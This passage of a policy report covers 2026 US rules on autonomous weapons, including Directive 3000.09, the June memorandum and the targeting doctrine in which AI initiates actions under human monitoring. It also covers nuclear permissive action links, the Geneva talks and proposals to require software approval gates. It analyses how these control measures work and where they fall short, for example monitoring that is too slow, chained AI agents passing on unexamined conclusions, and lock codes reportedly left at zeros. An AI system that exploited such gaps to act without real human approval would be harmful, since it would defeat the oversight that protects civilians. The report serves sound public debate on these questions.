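Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the first exemption. So the directive would not require senior review for the kind of weapon that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, although the testing and training duties would still apply. The restriction to equipment is also less protective than it sounds, because aircraft and vehicles usually have people in them.

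The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review, so the duty to allow for human judgment still applies.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 policy, called the 2023 text its first major update. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported experts' view that the directive refined an obscure review procedure and still did not forbid developing or using autonomous weapons.

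It's hard for outsiders to judge how strict the review is in practice, because they have no record of a refusal that would show where officials draw the line. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. Asked about this in January 2023, a defence official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or the reviews were secret.

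### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version seems to be the latest available to the public.

Lawyers at Crowell & Moring (2026) wrote that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The memorandum gives only general instructions for the new directive, which must take account of rapid advances in AI and ensure that the systems adopted respect the chain of command.

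Readers disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets the memorandum and an executive order issued the same week as more cautious than the administration's stance in 2025. The text has support for both readings, since it tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and obtain the newest models without delay but also requires AI to be reliable and controllable.

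The definition most relevant to a gate is that of "controllability", the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. It doesn't require anyone to approve an action before the system takes it. A human on the loop satisfies this definition, and someone who only reads the logs afterward might too.

The memorandum also affects who may hold the keys to a gate. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. A gate that needed a supplier's signature before each strike would clearly violate this requirement. The requirement would still allow officers to hold the keys, or the inspector general to sign off on changes to the gate's rules. OpenAI's power to withdraw its cloud service from the department is harder to reconcile with the memorandum.

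### AI that acts first

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine, its guidance on choosing targets, without publishing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

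The Pentagon responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This response describes present practice, so it does not contradict the chapter's account of a possible future. It does not specify which decisions are critical.

The doctrine also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It acknowledges that AI-assisted decisions need clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

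On the invented base, the change the doctrine foresees would mean removing the duty officer's approval and giving the officer a stop button. The gate could still enforce the zone, the hours and the type of target. Suppose the agent announces each release *T* seconds in advance, the officer needs *L* seconds to look at the video, and the stop signal takes *S* seconds to arrive. Monitoring can prevent a mistake only if

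*L* + *S* < *T*

If the officer's quickest useful look takes 40 seconds and the signal takes 2 seconds, the agent has to wait more than 42 seconds. A gate can enforce that wait, but the agent then acts no faster than it would if an officer approved the action after the same quick look. The main remaining difference is that when the officer is busy, asleep or dead, the weapon still fires if the officer only monitors it, but not if the gate requires approval.

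In June, on the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described a network of AI agents that would give commanders faster access to information and keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. The announcement didn't explain how the network would ensure this. If one agent's report becomes the next agent's input, an officer at the end of the chain may approve a conclusion whose original evidence nobody has examined, and a software gate on the weapon would still accept that approval.

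### Project Agincourt and the defence bill

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for a military command devoted to drones and other autonomous systems, and set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the schedule in a 30 November memo. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027.

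The memo's milestones cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, the commander and the powers the command needs from Congress. The Army has been more specific about weapons, issuing guidance on 1 October to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and missiles ("fires"), combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028, the National Law Review reported. Any of these systems that select their own targets will need senior review before fielding, unless the new version of Directive 3000.09 changes the procedure.

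Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence authorization bill for 2027 proposed a similar plan. It would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. In early October only the Senate committee's version had this provision, and it was uncertain whether the final bill would include it. This was apparently still undecided on 30 November, because the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The president can also create the command under existing law, though the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander.

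A command that runs its own tests would learn faster, because the people who use a weapon could report faults directly to the people who can fix them. But it would also have a reason to pass its own weapons in those tests. The directive's senior review gives some protection against this, since two of the three officials at each stage are civilians outside any combat command.

Other 2026 rules on approvals mostly favour speed. A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September tells the department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. It also forbids repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected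 copy in November. There is a good argument for speed, because soldiers without a working defence may die while they wait for approval. But a tight deadline also makes it tempting to decide that a new model or an extra tool is not a "material change".

A new software instruction that took effect on 8 September requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A gate on a weapon surely counts as safety-critical, so a coding agent could propose a new release zone, but a person would have to approve the edit.

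The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to give a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are better evidence of how closely the department follows its own guidance. The office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten positions by February, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

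### The stricter rule for nuclear weapons

Under US policy, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the government to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out that decision. In the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

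A framework issued with Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, NSM-25, went further and prohibited using AI to remove the human from these actions. Trump's June memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework. The statement in the 2025 act still stands, because a president can't repeal a statute by memorandum. But it is weaker than the framework's prohibition, because it only declares a policy and sets no penalty.

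The nuclear forces also enforce part of the human requirement in hardware. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered *permissive action links* for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where allied troops handled some of them. A permissive action link is a coded lock inside the weapon. In outline, it works like this:

1. The lock interrupts the weapon's arming system, so a crew that has the weapon but not the code can't set off a nuclear explosion.
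2. Higher command holds the code and sends it with the order to use the weapon.
3. The crew enters the code through a control device, and the lock compares it with the stored value.
4. If the code is right, arming can continue. On later models, too many wrong attempts disable the weapon.

The limit on attempts makes a correct guess very unlikely. For example, a thief allowed ten different guesses at a lock's six-digit code would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it.

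The lock is close to Anderson's ideal of a reference monitor because it is difficult to reach without damaging the weapon, is part of the only path to arming, and is simple enough to test thoroughly. Many weapons also have sensors that block arming until they detect the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration. These sensors are interlocks in the sense used for robots, and they work even if someone has stolen the code.

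A correct unlock code shows that whoever entered it had received it, but not that the president made the decision or made it calmly. The code also doesn't normally specify a target, so a bound approval on the invented base is narrower in that respect.

A lock's protection also depends on how people manage its codes. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. The Navy's submarine missiles had no such lock for decades, partly because a submarine might lose contact with the command that held the codes.

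An army that wanted similar locks on ordinary drones would face the submarine's problem every day, because jamming cuts drones off from their operators. It would also need far more codes than nuclear forces, which prepare for an order they hope never to receive. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Short-lived digital signatures make that many codes manageable, but jamming can block them too.

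### What the states wanted in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Earlier drafts described a system that can identify or select a target and engage it without intervention by a human user. Under the wording of those drafts, a drone that needs a person's approval for each release would fall outside the definition, as it does under Directive 3000.09.

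The convention's review conference opened on 16 November. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

About 100 countries supported regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Supporters fear that the weapons will soon be too common to regulate. The outlet attributes the opposition to the leading developers' wish for fewer restrictions. The United States has also argued for years that the existing law of war already governs these weapons and that greater precision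 can spare civilians. The precision argument has some force when a human crew would otherwise fire blindly, but it depends on the weapon identifying its targets correctly.

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the final negotiations ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

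The result was a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told reporters that the states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

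The experts now have a text to produce and a deadline, so the states have committed to more than another round of discussion. But a state that opposes binding rules gives up little by agreeing to such a mandate, because decisions require consensus and it can object again in 2028.

Support is much broader at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, though its resolutions don't bind states. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in early December and had apparently not done so by the start of the month.

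Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

### Should the law require a gate?

The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. Since 2021 it has proposed limiting other autonomous weapons by type of target, area and length of use, and the situations in which they may operate. Gates already enforce limits on area, time and target type, so a treaty or national law could require weapons to have gates.

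The best argument for requiring a software gate is that inspectors could test compliance. Nobody can write a pass-or-fail test for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but if a rule requires the gate to block every planned strike without a signed approval for that exact target, testers can send it 10,000 calls with missing, expired or altered approvals and count how many get through.

A gate also leaves a signed record of each approval, with the exact target and time. The official account of the F/A-18 shot down in 2003 and Hawley's account disagree on whether anyone decided to fire, and such a record would have settled that within a day. A rule in code also applies even when the office that teaches responsible AI has three people.

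Armed forces would probably object first that a gate that fails closed lets an enemy disable the weapon by jamming the link, which stops approvals and therefore strikes. The enemy may have no such gate on its own drones. This is a serious disadvantage, but for a planned attack on a building it usually means a delay, and an army that can't reach its drone also can't call off the strike if the building is now a school. The objection is decisive for missile defence, so the law would have to accept advance approval there.

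Lawyers may worry more that commanders would treat a valid signature as a substitute for the duty it was meant to support. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. A commander with a signed approval for every strike might claim to have met these duties, even if the reviews were hasty. A law could state that a signature is necessary but never sufficient. Courts and investigators would then have to examine how each approval was made, which takes time and access they often lack.

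Verification between states is the weakest point of a treaty requiring software gates. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking whether a drone has a gate, and its owner can replace the software an hour after the inspection. Major powers are unlikely to let rivals read their weapons' code. Such a treaty would therefore depend largely on trust, at least until a strike went wrong and the state that carried it out agreed to publish its records.

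National law is more likely to work than a treaty, because a government's own auditors can read the code and return without notice. The statute should specify the required result, such as a tamper-evident approval for each planned strike, and leave message formats and signature methods to technical standards that engineers can revise. A treaty is better suited to limits that apply regardless of the software, such as a ban on weapons that target people directly.

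### What a gate can prove about each requirement

A gate with signed records can prove, at most, that an authorised person approved a specific call at a specific time. US policy and the Geneva proposals require more than that, and people still have to check what is listed in the last column of the table.

| Requirement | What a gate and its records can prove | What they cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
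| Appropriate human judgment over force (Directive 3000.09) | An authorised person approved this exact call at this time | The person understood the situation and made an informed judgment |
| Engagements within the intended area and time (Directive 3000.09) | The call was inside the limits, by the gate's map and clock | The map was right, or the payload landed where the call specified |
| An operator who can stop a supervised weapon (Directive 3000.09) | The stop channel was working, and when anyone used it | The operator would notice a mistake in time |
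| Senior review before fielding (Directive 3000.09) | The installed software is the version that the officials approved | The review was thorough |
| AI that acts under human monitoring (April targeting doctrine) | Someone was logged in at the monitoring screen | That person was paying attention |
| Respect for the chain of command (June memorandum) | The approver held the required role at that moment | The approver was free to refuse |
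| Human decision on nuclear use (US policy) | Someone entered the correct code | The president gave the order, or had good reason to |
| No weapons that directly target people (ICRC proposal) | The register lists the target as an object | Nobody is inside it or beside it |
| A lawful attack (law of war) | A named person signed a legal assessment of this target | The attack was lawful |
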